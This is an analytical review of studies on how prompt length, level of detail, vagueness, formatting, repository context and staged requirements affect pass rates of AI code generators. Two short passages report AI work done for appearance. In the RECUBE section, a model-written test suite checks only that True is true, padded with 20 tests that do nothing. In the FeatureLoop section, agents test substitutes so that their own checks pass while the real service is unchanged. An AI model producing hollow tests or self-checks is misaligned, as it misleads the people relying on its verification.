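A long prompt often describes a harder task, which needs more code and may come with more or stricter tests. Any of these can cause failures, so long prompts would still fail more often even if length itself had no effect. This is confounding, in which a third factor influences both things a researcher compares.

Suppose a tool solves 90% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones, regardless of the prompt's length, and most of the hard problems have long prompts:

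| | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 72 of 80 solved | 18 of 20 solved |
| Hard problems | 8 of 20 solved | 32 of 80 solved |
| All problems | 80% solved | 50% solved |

The tool's pass rate is 30 percentage points lower on long prompts, but the gap disappears among problems of similar difficulty.

Two studies compared correct and incorrect answers to problems with the same difficulty label. *Is ChatGPT the Ultimate Programming Assistant* (2023) tested ChatGPT, Codex and another model on LeetCode problems, which are labeled easy, medium or hard. Within the levels that had enough solved problems to analyze, prompts were shorter for correct answers than for incorrect ones. *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation* (2024) found that incorrect programs were longer than correct ones at every difficulty level of LiveCodeBench. Its explanation is that a model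 attends less to the prompt as the program it is writing gets longer. But three levels control for difficulty only coarsely, because two "medium" problems can differ a great deal in difficulty, and the harder one may well need both a longer description and a longer program.

*Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024) examined prompt length and complexity together and found them strongly correlated. Among prompts of similar complexity, length made little difference to the share of faulty code, which the paper calls hallucinatory code. It concluded that complexity largely explains the apparent effect of length. This is the most direct evidence here on confounding, but it comes from reading a scatter plot, and the models tested are now old.

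Confounding can also hide the harm that longer prompts do. Some prompts are long because they contain examples and precise definitions, which make a problem easier. In the same paper, the share of faulty code tended to fall at first as prompts got longer.

Artificial tasks give researchers more control over difficulty. In the Codex chain experiment, every problem draws on the same 13 operations, so long chains don't contain harder operations than short ones. But each added operation lengthens both the prompt and the program, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

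*Is ChatGPT the Ultimate Programming Assistant* found that shorter prompts went with more correct answers, and it advises programmers to write clear and concise prompts. The finding does not support the advice, because the shorter and longer prompts described different problems. Testing the advice requires changing the prompt while keeping the problem and its tests the same. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* did this, and adding instructions about format, persona and urgency hardly changed the pass rates of the GPT-4.1 models.

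## Changing how much the prompt says about the same task

In an experiment that changes only the prompt, any difference in the score comes from the prompt or from chance.

### Deleting the description or the function name

Yetiştiren and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind in their 2023 comparison. In the first, they deleted the docstring, including its examples, and left only the function's name and parameters. In the second, they kept the docstring but renamed every function "foo". All three tools are now long out of date. The strict pass rates on HumanEval were:

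| Tool | Full prompt | No docstring | Function renamed "foo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 65.2% | 22.0% | 61.6% |
| Copilot | 46.3% | 20.1% | 42.1% |
| CodeWhisperer | 31.1% | 14.6% | 27.4% |

Without docstrings, each tool solved fewer than half as many problems. ChatGPT's lead over Copilot shrank from 18.9 points to 1.9, so most of its advantage came from making better use of the docstrings. Most of Copilot's improvement since the version Yetistiren and colleagues tested in 2022 also came from this. The newer version scored 17.6 points higher with docstrings, but without them the two versions scored 20.1% and 19.5%.

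The HumanEval function `will_it_fly` takes the parameters `q` and `w`. It should return True if the list `q` reads the same in both directions and its sum is at most `w`, which the name doesn't indicate. CodeWhisperer solved the problem when the prompt included the docstring. Without it, the tool wrote a function that treats `q` as a number and returns "YES" or "NO".

Deleting the docstring did not lower the per-problem score on 45.1% of the problems for Copilot, 51.2% for ChatGPT and 63.4% for CodeWhisperer. Yetiştiren's team attributes this to function and parameter names that already describe the task. These percentages include problems on which the tool passed no tests even with the full prompt, so its score could not fall. Copilot had 50 such problems out of 164. Of the other 114, it did as well or better without the docstring on only 24 (21%). The corresponding figures were 64 of 144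 (44%) for ChatGPT and 57 of 117 (49%) for CodeWhisperer.

Renaming the functions lowered each tool's score by about 4 points, or six or seven problems. ChatGPT's overall score varied between identical runs with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.2 points for the difference between two runs. A 4-point drop for one tool could easily be chance. However, all three tools did worse, as did the older Copilot, which fell from 28.7% to 26.8%. If renaming had no effect, all four scores would drop about 6% of the time. Function names probably help a little when the prompt also has a description, but these experiments can't show how much.

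Döderlein, Khelladi and colleagues (2022), in *Piloting Copilot and Codex*, deleted the examples and the description from the prompts separately. Copilot's pass rate on HumanEval was 31.1% with the original prompts, 30.5% without the examples and 8.5% without any documentation, so it relied mainly on the description. On LeetCode problems, deleting the description had mixed effects, and Codex's pass rate in Python rose from 30.3% to 41.0%. Replacing the function name with random letters lowered the pass rate of both tools in all six programming languages, by 4 to 20 points. LeetCode solutions are common on GitHub, so the models may have needed only the name to reproduce a solution from their training data.

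Pass rates also fell after some changes that removed no information from the prompt. When Döderlein's team added a standard line naming the Python interpreter at the top of the file, Copilot's pass rate on HumanEval fell from 31.1% to 17.1%. So, at least for tools of that time, a drop after a deletion is not always due to the missing information.

### From a bare signature to full detail

An experiment that deletes the whole docstring compares only two levels of detail. *More Than a Score* (Zi, Menon and Guha, 2025) introduced PartialOrderEval, which gives a model 41 prompts for each problem. The shortest contains only the function signature and any necessary setup code. To produce the fullest, GPT-4.1 read the original prompt and the reference solution and described step by step how to write the function.

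The other 39 prompts are shortened versions of the fullest one. Seven are summaries of 10 to 200 words, 16 keep a random 20% to 80% of the paragraphs, and 16 leave out a continuous block of sentences. The prompts form a partial order, so only some pairs can be ranked. For example, a 100-word summary ranks above a 50-word summary, but a summary and a text with missing paragraphs have no obvious ranking.

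Zi and colleagues tested four Qwen2.5-Coder models and four Llama 3 models, all now old, on HumanEval and on two parts of ParEval, a benchmark of scientific programming in C++. One part has 60 ordinary problems. The other has 60 problems that require OpenMP, a standard way to divide a program's work among several processor cores. The results for the largest Qwen model, with one program per prompt, were:

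| Prompt | HumanEval | ParEval with OpenMP |
|---|---|---|
| Signature only | 28.0% | 48.3% |
| 200-word summary | 92.1% | 80.0% |
| Fullest prompt | 86.0% | 96.7% |
| Benchmark's original prompt | 86.6% | 66.7% |

On HumanEval, pass@1 rose quickly to 79.9% with 50 words and 86.0% with 100, then changed little. On the OpenMP problems, it kept rising up to the fullest prompt, ending 30 points higher than with the original. On the ordinary ParEval problems, it rose from 80.0% with the original prompts to 98.3% with the fullest.

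HumanEval probably levels off early because about 100 words are enough to state everything a short Python function must do. An OpenMP problem also requires a method for dividing the work among cores. One such problem is to compute prefix sums, where each output is the sum of all the inputs so far (1, 7, 4 becomes 1, 8, 12). Each output depends on every earlier input, so the cores cannot simply handle separate parts of the list. The original prompt defines the task in one sentence and an example. A 25-word summary of the fullest prompt adds the method, which is to split the list into chunks, compute each chunk's sums and then add the totals of the earlier chunks.

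The fullest prompts score highly partly because of how the researchers built them. GPT-4.1 wrote them from a working solution, and Zi's team edited or regenerated 25 of the 120 ParEval prompts because the largest Qwen model did not pass often enough with them. The 96.7% therefore measures how well the model carries out a method that someone else has already worked out, and a programmer who could write such a prompt would have done much of the work.

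Zi and colleagues suggest that very long prompts may confuse the model, which could explain the drop on HumanEval from 92.1% to 86.0%. The drop is ten problems in a single run, so it is weak evidence. The model scored 74.7% on HumanEval with 80% of the fullest prompt's paragraphs, less than with a 50-word summary, which is a clearer sign that length is not what matters. Removing paragraphs may leave out requirements that a short summary can still mention.

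The level of detail also affects comparisons between models. With 80% of the paragraphs, the largest Qwen model (14 billion parameters) led the smallest (1.5 billion) by 16 points on HumanEval and by 34 on the OpenMP problems.

### When a vaguer prompt does better

Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, made three kinds of change to the prompts of HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. They deleted one requirement, replaced precise words and names with vaguer ones, or added typing and formatting errors. In one vaguer prompt, for example, the function `intersperse` became `place_between`. GPT-5-mini made the changes, and another model and three researchers checked samples or all of them for quality. Ten models then wrote one program per prompt at temperature 0. The average change in pass@1, in percentage points, was:

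| Change to the prompt | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One requirement deleted | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Vaguer wording | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Typing and formatting errors | −1.5 | −0.4 |

Even the strongest models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 (both from 2025), lost 9.7 points each on HumanEval when a requirement was missing from the prompt.

Akli and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to redundancy. A LiveCodeBench prompt has a description, limits on the inputs, a definition of the input and output format, and worked examples, which partly repeat one another. In one problem, the program has to find the smallest possible sum of a list of n distinct positive integers in which no two add up to k. Without the words "distinct positive", the task has no answer, because negative numbers could make the sum arbitrarily small. But a careful reader can work out the missing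 words from one of the examples, which gives 18 for n = 5 and k = 4, since 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 18.

Redundancy explains less of the difference than the averages suggest. Vaguer wording broke about the same share of working solutions on both benchmarks:

| Ten models combined | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with the original prompt | about 1,200 of 1,640 | about 2,580 of 10,550 |
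| Solved before, failed with vaguer wording | 195 (16%) | 430 (17%) |
| Failed before, solved with vaguer wording | 79 | 411 |

The net effect on LiveCodeBench was close to zero because the models had failed about three quarters of its problems, so many could change from failure to success. On HumanEval they had already solved almost three quarters, so more working solutions could break. Leaving out a requirement broke 20% of the working solutions on HumanEval and 15% on LiveCodeBench, which suggests that redundancy may give some protection.

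The new successes are more surprising. Akli's team propose that certain words in a prompt lead a model to a memorized solution that does not fit the problem, and that removing those words makes the model work from the problem itself. In one example, the task is to find the shortest trip that visits every city in a road network without loops. The right answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the longest path through the network. With the original prompt, the model subtracted only the longest single road and got 14 instead of 11. Without the statement that roads are at most 10⁹ long, the model wrote a correct program. The team's explanation is that this limit and a warning about overflow (numbers too large to store) had led the model to the wrong formula.

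But if a model is close to solving a problem, any small change to the prompt may turn a failure into a success or the reverse. The typing and formatting errors were not supposed to remove information, yet they turned 296 failures on LiveCodeBench into successes, about as many as deleting a requirement did (294). If misleading requirements were a major cause of failure, deleting them should have helped more often than adding typos.

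Akli and colleagues also point out that some problems improved for several models, which would suggest a flaw in the original prompt, but chance alone would produce about as many. With vaguer wording, 69 problems changed from failure to success for at least two of the ten models, and with a deleted requirement, 27 did. If each model's new successes fell at random among the 1,055 problems, the expected numbers would be about 58 and 31. Chance would probably produce even more, because the same problems are likely to be borderline for different models.

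The researchers also read the programs. They attributed 21 of Claude Sonnet 4's 54 new successes after a deletion to how the program reads its input, and 19 to the removal of text that had suggested a wrong algorithm. They found no causal link in only four. They came up with these explanations after seeing the results, and a reader could probably find similar ones for the successes that a deletion turned into failures. Akli and colleagues describe the study as a source of hypotheses and say that small changes may be random. Some prompts may well mislead models, but the results don't show that vagueness helps. Sampling each version of a prompt repeatedly would show which improvements last.

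### Examples, tests and formatting

*Analyzing Prompt Influence on Automated Method Generation* (Fagadau, Mariani and colleagues, 2024) examined which parts of a prompt matter. It varied up to eight features of the prompts for 200 Java methods, 100 from GitHub projects and 100 from LeetCode. Three features concerned style, such as present or future tense. The other five concerned content, such as examples, a one-sentence summary, or the correct behavior in boundary cases such as an empty input. Trying every combination produced 124,800 prompts for a version of Copilot much older than the current one.

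On the LeetCode methods, only examples and summaries in the prompt had a statistically significant effect on whether the code passed its tests; boundary cases and limits on the input did not. Copilot's code passed for 7,246 of the 57,600 prompts with examples (12.6%) and 6,673 of the 57,600 without (11.6%). On the GitHub methods, mentioning boundary cases made the code longer but did not make it correct more often.

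Even the effect of examples was only one percentage point, and its statistical significance is uncertain. The test treated all 115,200 LeetCode prompts as independent, but each method appears in 1,152 versions, so a few methods could account for the whole difference.

Including the actual tests in the prompt has a much larger effect. In *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025), this raised the pass rates of all five models tested, including GPT-5-nano, even when the prompt described the tests as only for evaluation. Pass@5 nearly doubled for the strongest models. The tests define the task more precisely, but a model can fit its program to them, so these results are not comparable with scores on hidden tests.

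Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026), in *PromptResponse*, changed the format of the HumanEval prompts while keeping their wording. They put each prompt into JSON, Markdown and YAML, three common ways of dividing a text into labeled parts. They also had a small Mistral model rewrite the docstrings to make them clearer. GPT-4o, which is no longer current, attempted each version of each problem ten times:

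| Version of the prompts | Mean pass rate | Problems failed in all ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Markdown | 89.0% | 4.9% |
| Original | 88.6% | 3.7% |
| YAML | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| Rewritten by Mistral | 74.8% | 18.3% |

None of the three formats differed significantly from the original. Thureck's team recommend trying JSON anyway, but its 1.5-point lead is weak evidence for doing so. Their statistical test was not paired, so it may have missed a small real effect.

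The rewritten prompts did significantly worse. Thureck and colleagues suggest that Mistral had adapted the text to its own training rather than to GPT-4o's. The results fit better with a simpler explanation, that the rewriting dropped or changed requirements in some prompts. The share of problems that GPT-4o never solved rose by 14.6 points, about as much as the mean pass rate fell. A style that merely suited GPT-4o less well would probably have made many problems somewhat harder, but instead about 24 more problems failed every time. The researchers checked only a sample of the rewritten prompts, so they could have missed such errors.

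General instructions also seem to matter less than the description of the task. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026) varied the specificity of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the task. For GPT-OSS-20B at temperature 0, the differences in pass@1 from the basic version were small enough to be due to chance.

### Why longer prompts fail more often and shorter ones do too

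Code generators tend to fail more often on problems with longer prompts, as the earlier comparisons showed, but shortening the prompt for a single problem usually causes more failures. A simple model shows how both can be true.

Suppose that a task consists of separate requirements and that each takes ten words to state. A tool gets a stated requirement right 95% of the time. If the prompt leaves out a requirement, the tool has to guess, and it guesses right 50% of the time when the requirement is unusual and 90% of the time when it is obvious. The program passes only if every requirement is right, and the requirements are independent. The pass rates are:

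| Task | Complete prompt | Two unusual requirements missing | Two obvious requirements missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small task, 4 requirements | 40 words: 81% | 20 words: 23% | 20 words: 73% |
| Large task, 12 requirements | 120 words: 54% | 100 words: 15% | 100 words: 48% |

Of the two complete prompts, the longer one has the lower pass rate, 54% against 81%. The large task has more requirements, which makes it harder and its prompt longer. But shortening the prompt doesn't make the task smaller. Leaving two unusual requirements out of either prompt cuts its pass rate to 28% of what it was, since (0.5 / 0.95)² ≈ 0.28.

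The model also explains much of the other evidence. Leaving out obvious requirements does little harm, which is consistent with tools solving some HumanEval problems from the function name alone. Once a prompt states every requirement, more words don't help, so the curve for simple Python functions levels off. In the OpenMP problems, the method for dividing the work is like an unusual requirement that the tool often guesses wrong, so describing it keeps raising the pass rate.

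The model leaves out a tool's sensitivity to wording, so it cannot explain why a line naming the Python interpreter lowered Copilot's score by 14 points, or why typing errors turned some failures into successes. It also leaves out the effort of writing a complete prompt, which may exceed the effort of writing the code.

Evidence from human participants supports the same conclusion. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), about 70 people wrote programs with a language model, and one group that specified the task differently had lower failure rates. The number and length of its prompts did not explain this advantage.

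## Whole repositories and changing requirements as the prompt

A 250-word docstring is long for HumanEval, but current tools often receive tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, most of them existing code rather than a description of the task. The extra text gives the tool more material to search for what it needs without necessarily making the task larger, so it can improve the result, make no difference or make it worse.

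### Rebuilding one file from the rest of the repository

RECUBE (Hong et al., March 2026) tests how well models use this material. Its problems come from 20 popular repositories created after January 2025, so that the tested models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The team divided the repositories into 40 groups of files, each with its own function, and chose up to ten central Python files per group, 366 in total.

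Each problem is one of these files with its import lines deleted and every function body replaced with a line that raises an error. The signatures and any docstrings remain. The prompt contains this blanked file, the other files in the group, the project's documentation and descriptions of the external packages it uses. It contains no description of what the functions should do, so the model has to infer this from the rest of the code, especially the code that calls them.

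Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the tests, and the team checked that the original files passed them. The team also asked for tests hard enough to catch subtle errors, but almost any program would pass at least one of the suites. That suite, shown as an example in the paper, checks only that True is true and then adds 20 tests that do nothing.

The larger version of the benchmark merges groups that come from the same repository. It reuses 138 of the target files with the same tests, but the average prompt grows from 71,000 tokens to 146,000 and the longest from 111,000 to 338,000. Since the target files and tests stay the same, any change in the score comes from the added context or from chance. The paper gives the scores on the large set and the changes, from which the standard scores follow:

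| Model | Context window (tokens) | Averaged correctness, standard | Averaged correctness, large | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small | 131,000 | 29.9% | 13.7% | −16.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 256,000 | 37.3% | 38.4% | +1.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 400,000 | 54.8% | 55.9% | +1.0 |

All three models date from 2025. One point equals about one and a half files, so the two gains are too small to show that the extra code helped, though they suggest it did little harm to these two models' results.

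### Input that does not fit

Devstral's score fell by 16.2 points, mostly because the prompt exceeded the model's length limit on 54 of the 138 files (39.1%) and those runs ended in errors. If these files were as hard as the others, the errors account for about 11.7 points of the drop, and prompts that did fit account for the other 4.5. Longer prompts therefore probably also lowered Devstral's score when they were within the limit.

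When Devstral worked as an agent and opened files itself, it scored almost the same on the standard set (33.5%) and the large set (33.7%). *Same Model, Different Harness* found a similar pattern. Shortening old tool results helped a great deal with a small context window, but not with a window of 262,144 tokens, which fewer than 1% of the tasks filled.

### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

A model can also miss information it needs when the prompt fits in its context window. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines effective context length as the largest input at which a model still reaches a chosen level of reliability on a given kind of work. This can be far below the advertised window. It cites LongCodeU, a 2025 benchmark in which nine models became much worse at understanding code beyond 32,000 tokens, although their windows ranged from 128,000 to a million tokens. They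 had the most trouble with relationships between separate pieces of code.

Most of a repository is irrelevant to any one change. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for the security of generated code, measured what share of the definitions needed for a fix each kind of prompt contained. A prompt with as much of the repository as fits into 128,000 tokens contained 63% of them, while a 7,200-token prompt made of passages that Claude Code selected contained 47%.

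Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, tested whether models can use a long prompt that contains everything they need. They built 64,000-token prompts for 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks and included every file that the developers' fix changes. The models had to write the whole patch in one response. Qwen3-Coder 30B solved 7% of the tasks and GPT-5-nano solved none, although GPT-5-nano solved 31% when it worked as an agent.

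The researchers conclude that current models can't handle prompts of this length. But many of the patches failed because they had wrong line numbers or named files that don't exist, and an agent that edits files directly can notice and correct such errors. The experiment has no results for short prompts in the same format, so it can't separate the effect of length from the effect of writing a patch in one go. Both models are also small and no longer current.

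*Reasoning Shift* kept the problems the same and changed what surrounded them. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports results for two models on 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems:

| Model | Problem alone | Long input | Conversation with several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 87% | 85% | 81% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89% | 88% | 83% |

The losses with a long input, which was limited to about 30,000 tokens, are small enough to be due to chance. The losses in conversations are clearer, and the models also reasoned less there. Qwen's average fell from 22,837 reasoning tokens to 6,222.

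Stronger agents also do worse when they have to connect more code. In *WitnessGym* (2026), an agent has to write a test that exposes a bug. One experiment used 400 cases, all with the same kind of bug, a reversed condition. It sorted them into four equal groups by the length of the execution context, which is roughly the code that runs on the way to the bug. From the group with the shortest contexts to the group with the longest, the success rate of Codex with GPT-5.4 fell from 80% to 52%, and that of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell by 36 points. With 100 cases per group, drops this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

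The success rate fell whether or not the agents had the execution context, so prompt length can't be the only reason. A longer path to the bug means the agents must reconstruct more intermediate steps, much as a longer chain of operations makes a short prompt harder.

*Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) measured the effect of prompt length more directly, but it scored answers to questions about code rather than generated programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered between 44% and 54% of the questions correctly at every length from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. The form of the question mattered more. At 32,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 80.5% when it could choose from a list of answers and 42.5% without the list.

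### Missing documentation

Prompts sometimes leave out information about what the code should do. In RECUBE, 54.5% of the target files have no docstrings, and another 27.5% have only one-line descriptions. Only 10.9% have detailed docstrings with arguments, return values and examples. Hong's team does not report scores by level of documentation, so the results don't show how many failures the missing docstrings cause.

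Docstrings may not be enough. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026) posed 45 questions, based on tests, about 15 classes (bundles of data and functions). The model got 27 right with the full source code, 6 with only signatures and docstrings, and 4 with a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The sample is small, but with the source code the model also got right every question it had answered correctly from the shorter texts. A model that rebuilds a blanked file similarly works without the full source code, but it can see how other files use the missing code.

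Giving an agent the structure of a repository can help with one part of the task and hurt another. In *PolyCodeEval* (2026), agents wrote repositories either from an empty folder or from a skeleton. The skeleton raised the share of repositories that passed every test by 8.6 points for both agents, to 31.0% for Claude Code and 29.3% for Codex. But the share that could be built at all fell by 12.0 points for Claude Code and 3.5 for Codex. The percentages fit a set of 58 repositories. If so, each 8.6-point gain is only five repositories and could partly be chance.

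### Supplying everything or letting an agent search

On RECUBE, Hong and colleagues compared a single prompt containing everything with an agent that explored the files through the command line. They also gave the agent extra tools that list which files call the missing functions. The table shows averaged correctness:

| Model and set | Everything in the prompt | Agent | Agent with extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
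| Devstral Small, standard | 30.2% | 35.2% | 38.5% |
| Devstral Small, large | 13.7% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, standard | 38.5% | 38.9% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, large | 38.4% | 35.5% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini, standard | 54.0% | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini, large | 55.9% | 54.5% | 57.7% |

The standard rows cover all 366 files, and the large rows cover only 138. The team explains the results by saying that searching helps less as the context window grows. That fits the large set, where Devstral gained 20 points from searching. But Devstral also gained 5 points from searching on the standard set, where even the longest prompt, at 111,000 tokens, should fit into its window. Devstral may be worse than the other two models at using long inputs, or it may benefit more from working in steps.

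For GPT-5 Mini, the plain agent cost about 12 cents per file on the standard set, 4.5 times as much as the single prompt, and scored lower. The agent with extra tools cost about the same as the plain agent and scored higher than the single prompt. Its strict pass rate was also higher than that of GPT-5 with the full context. Searching the repository is therefore worthwhile when it doesn't fit in the context, when the model handles long inputs badly, or when good tools lead the agent to the relevant files. If everything fits and the model can use it, a single prompt is cheaper and can be just as good.

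An agent that searches a repository reads the current code and needs no index, but file listings and source code accumulate in its context, according to *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026). One remedy is to have a sub-agent search in a separate context and return only a short result.

Another approach is to give the agent the code it will probably need before it starts. *Context Has a Price* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with packages of up to about 14,000 tokens, chosen by a code search model. The agents, which ran on open-weight models, used 18% to 34% fewer commands for reading and searching. Random code of the same length didn't have this effect. But the runs cost 33% to 42% more, even when already processed text was billed at a tenth of the normal price, because each step adds another charge for the package.

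The share of tasks solved did not measurably change, and on 217 new tasks the difference was zero. Even when the researchers gave agents the correct places to edit, the gain was 5.8 points, which could be due to chance. Finding the right code was apparently not the main obstacle for these models.

### Requirements that arrive over time

Users rarely give a tool all their requirements at once. They try the result, ask for more and report what is broken. Each request lengthens the conversation and adds something that has to keep working. *FronTalk* (2026), which tests models on building websites over many turns, separates these two effects. Most models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost features they had built earlier, though those two otherwise coped well with conversations of more than 100,000 tokens. Claude 4 Sonnet got much worse in later turns and improved when the researchers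 shortened its context. All of these models are now old.

FeatureLoop, an October 2026 benchmark by Feng and colleagues, covers newer models. It has 61 tasks from 34 repositories, each divided into two to eight stages. In a task from the drawing program Excalidraw, the agent first adds a menu for creating connected shapes. In later stages, the connecting line must follow a shape when the user drags it, and users must be able to convert, blur and clip shapes. The agent succeeds only if the final program passes the tests for every requirement and the tests for what already worked in the repository.

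Twelve models attempted every task in three ways, all in Claude Code. They received all requirements at once, or one stage at a time, or one stage at a time with reports of failures. Each report described up to two problems that a user could observe, and the agent had at most two chances per stage to fix them. The table shows the share of tasks solved:

| Model | All at once | In stages | In stages with failure reports |
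|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 54.1% | 70.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% |
| Hy3 | 21.3% | 32.8% | 36.1% |
| All 12 models | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% |

The same requirements were easier to meet in stages than in one long request. One reason may be that the agents did more work in stages. They used an average of 6.9 million tokens when given everything at once, 12.1 million in stages and 17.8 million with failure reports. The failure reports also reveal information from the hidden tests, so the scores in the last column are not comparable with ordinary benchmark scores.

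Part of the gain in the setting with reports is due to chance. Across all models, 119 attempts succeeded in that setting where the corresponding attempt without reports had failed, but in 57 of the 119 the agent never received a report.

Success fell as requirements accumulated. In stages without failure reports, 75.3% of the programs met the first stage's requirements, but only 51.6% were fully correct at the end. The runs with reports show why. After an agent's first response to a new request, the new feature worked in 70.3% of cases, but everything requested so far worked in only 61.4%. Of the requirements that had once worked and were checked again at a later stage, 11.4% failed. When an agent received a report after failing a stage, it got the whole stage right within two revisions only 15.4% of the time.

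The number of stages alone doesn't determine difficulty. With failure reports, the models solved 90.5% of the tasks on software libraries, which averaged 3.4 stages, but only 31.0% of those on browser applications, which averaged 3.9. The paper doesn't give success rates by number of stages.

Partial credit changes the ranking here too. GPT-6 Astra solved the most tasks, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash met a larger average share of the final requirements (86.5% against 82.2%).

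### Requirements, planning or coding

In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (August 2026) tried to find where the work went wrong, which a failed test doesn't show. Their benchmark has 163 bug fixes and new features from 31 Python and Java repositories. They combined three harnesses (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) with six models and ran each combination twice on every task. By SWE-bench's strict rule, the agents solved 31.5% of the tasks on average, and the best combination, OpenCode with Kimi K3, solved 49.7%.

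For every task, the benchmark also has a plan for the change and a list of requirements that the request leaves unstated. GPT-5.4 drafted both using the request, the repository and the developers' solution, and two of the researchers reviewed them. In one task, a user complains that importing tab-separated files removes spaces at the start and end of values even when the trimming option is off. An unstated requirement is that the import of comma-separated files must not change.

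Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then compared each failed run with these references and assigned the failure to the earliest stage at which the agent had gone wrong. It agreed with human reviewers on 46 of 50 failures. The shares of all runs, which varied between the 18 combinations, were:

| Stage of the failure | Share of all runs |
|---|---|
| Understanding the requirements | 24.5–46.0% |
| Planning | 5.5–17.8% |
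| Writing the code | 7.4–37.4% |

Overall, 46.7% of runs failed at requirements or planning, about two thirds of all failures. Tools with similar scores can fail for different reasons. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, Codex solved 40.5% of the tasks and Claude Code 39.3%, but Codex failed at requirements in 26.4% of its runs and Claude Code in 40.5%.

The method probably overstates the role of missed requirements in failures. When an agent misses a requirement and also writes faulty code, the method records only the missed requirement, because it classifies each failure by its earliest error. And since the references come from the developers' solution, some "missed requirements" may be choices that no one could have inferred from the request, like the function name in the pylint example.

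The data on planning are also hard to interpret, because agents may plan well without writing the plan down. Zhou's team measured how much of the reference plan appeared in each agent's recorded work. Claude Code identified 79.7% of the places to change and OpenCode only 43.8%, yet OpenCode solved slightly more tasks (33.0% against 32.8%).

A stronger test would give agents the unstated requirements and measure how many more tasks they solve. FeatureLoop partly answers this question. In one of its three settings, agents received the complete specification and still solved only 40.3% of the tasks.

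Feng and colleagues also examined all 263 failed runs in the setting with failure reports. The most common main causes were incorrect behavior in otherwise relevant code (26.6%), code that didn't build or run (26.2%) and working code that the program never used (21.7%). In 75.3% of the failures, the agent either hadn't checked the feature as a user would or had tested a substitute. In one example, an internal function passed the agent's own test while the running service still used the old code.
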